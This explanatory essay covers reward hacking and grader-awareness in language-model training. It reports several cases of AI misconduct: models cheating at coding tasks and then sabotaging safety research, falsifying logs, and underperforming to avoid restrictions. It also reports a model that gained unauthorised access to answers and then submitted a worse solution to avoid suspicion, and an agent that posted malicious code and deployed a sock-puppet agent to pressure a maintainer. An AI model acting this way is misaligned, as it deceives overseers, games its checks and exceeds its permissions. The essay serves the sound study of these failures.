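Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training process where such cheating was possible. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

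Ordinary RLHF only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats, like the prompts in its safety training, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures were more effective: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which is called *inoculation prompting*. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but it no longer led to wider misbehaviour, plausibly because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation a partial remedy and cite later work in which some undesirable behaviour remained.

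Reward hacking and reasoning about rewards do not have to spread in this way. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the o3 run that Højmark's team later measured. The model increasingly reasoned about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it, even in tests where its reasoning did not get longer. Yet it showed no misalignment on two of the tests from Anthropic's study, possibly because it had rarely succeeded in cheating during training. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can learn to reason about its grader without becoming misaligned, and that successful cheating is the greater danger.

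System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, contain similar observations from 2026. Højmark and colleagues summarise three from Anthropic:

- **Claude Mythos Preview:** the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- **Claude Opus 4.8:** a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.
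- **Claude Fable 5:** the model's internal activity distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and did so increasingly as training went on. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

The result for Fable 5 is the most informative because it came from an intervention, which showed that the model's representation of the grader was helping it earn reward. It does not show that the model would try to please the grader against its developers' wishes, which is what the grader gap measures.

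### Christiano's assessment in 2026

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work that made RLHF practical, now doubts that better feedback will be enough. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview Patel (2026) published in November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will themselves find a solution as they improve.

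Byrnes's worry about the reward button applies to that hope too. If AI systems do the alignment research, someone has to judge it, and the systems can be rewarded for convincing the judge even when they are wrong.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on a lecture that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in Toronto that month. They called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it gives a system an incentive to score well rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent put the task before honesty, but we can't tell from a single incident whether it was pursuing a high score, the task itself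 or neither.

Christiano's odds are a personal judgement, and other approaches might work better in combination than alone. He expects better graders to help for a time and then stop being enough. The same pattern also follows from a simple argument about what feedback can distinguish.

### When good conduct and grader-pleasing look alike

Suppose one policy does what its designers intend, and another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the second always predicts correctly, and the grader rewards the wrong behaviour in 100 of 10,000 training episodes, the two policies earn the same reward in 9,900 episodes and the second earns more in the other 100. A grader that made only 10 mistakes would shrink this advantage, and a perfect grader would leave the two policies with equal reward. Training favours the first policy only when the second mispredicts what the grader will reward,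 and the second could then improve by learning to predict more accurately, without changing its aim.

Better graders therefore reduce the pressure on a model to seek reward, but they create no pressure against doing so. This matters less if the model has already learned from human writing to do what people ask before reinforcement learning begins, because a grader that is seldom wrong gives it little reason to change. That is an argument for finding and closing loopholes before a model learns to use them. Once a model does seek reward, punishing bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader punishes.

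Feedback can still correct any behaviour that the grader notices. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats misbehaviour that developers can easily detect and train away as the easy case. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint of o3 with the released model, which had been through alignment training. The table shows how often each reasoned about oversight or scoring and how often it misbehaved, in per cent.

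| Test | Reasoning about oversight | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

On the first test, the training almost eliminated the misbehaviour. The model may have come to value honest records, or it may have learned that graders want them and stopped writing about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell which. On the second test, both figures rose. Training directly against the reasoning would be risky, because the model might learn to hide it, and developers would then lose one of their few ways to detect the problem.

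A test of the model's reasons has to create situations in which the two policies would act differently, as measuring the grader gap does. This measurement could also help explain the results on beneficial traits, since higher scores on alignment tests could come from better aims or from a better understanding of graders. Neither research team has reported a grader gap for the model trained on those traits. If its gap were smaller than the baseline's, the feedback would probably have changed what the model was trying to do. A larger gap would suggest that the model had mainly learned what graders of good behaviour look for.
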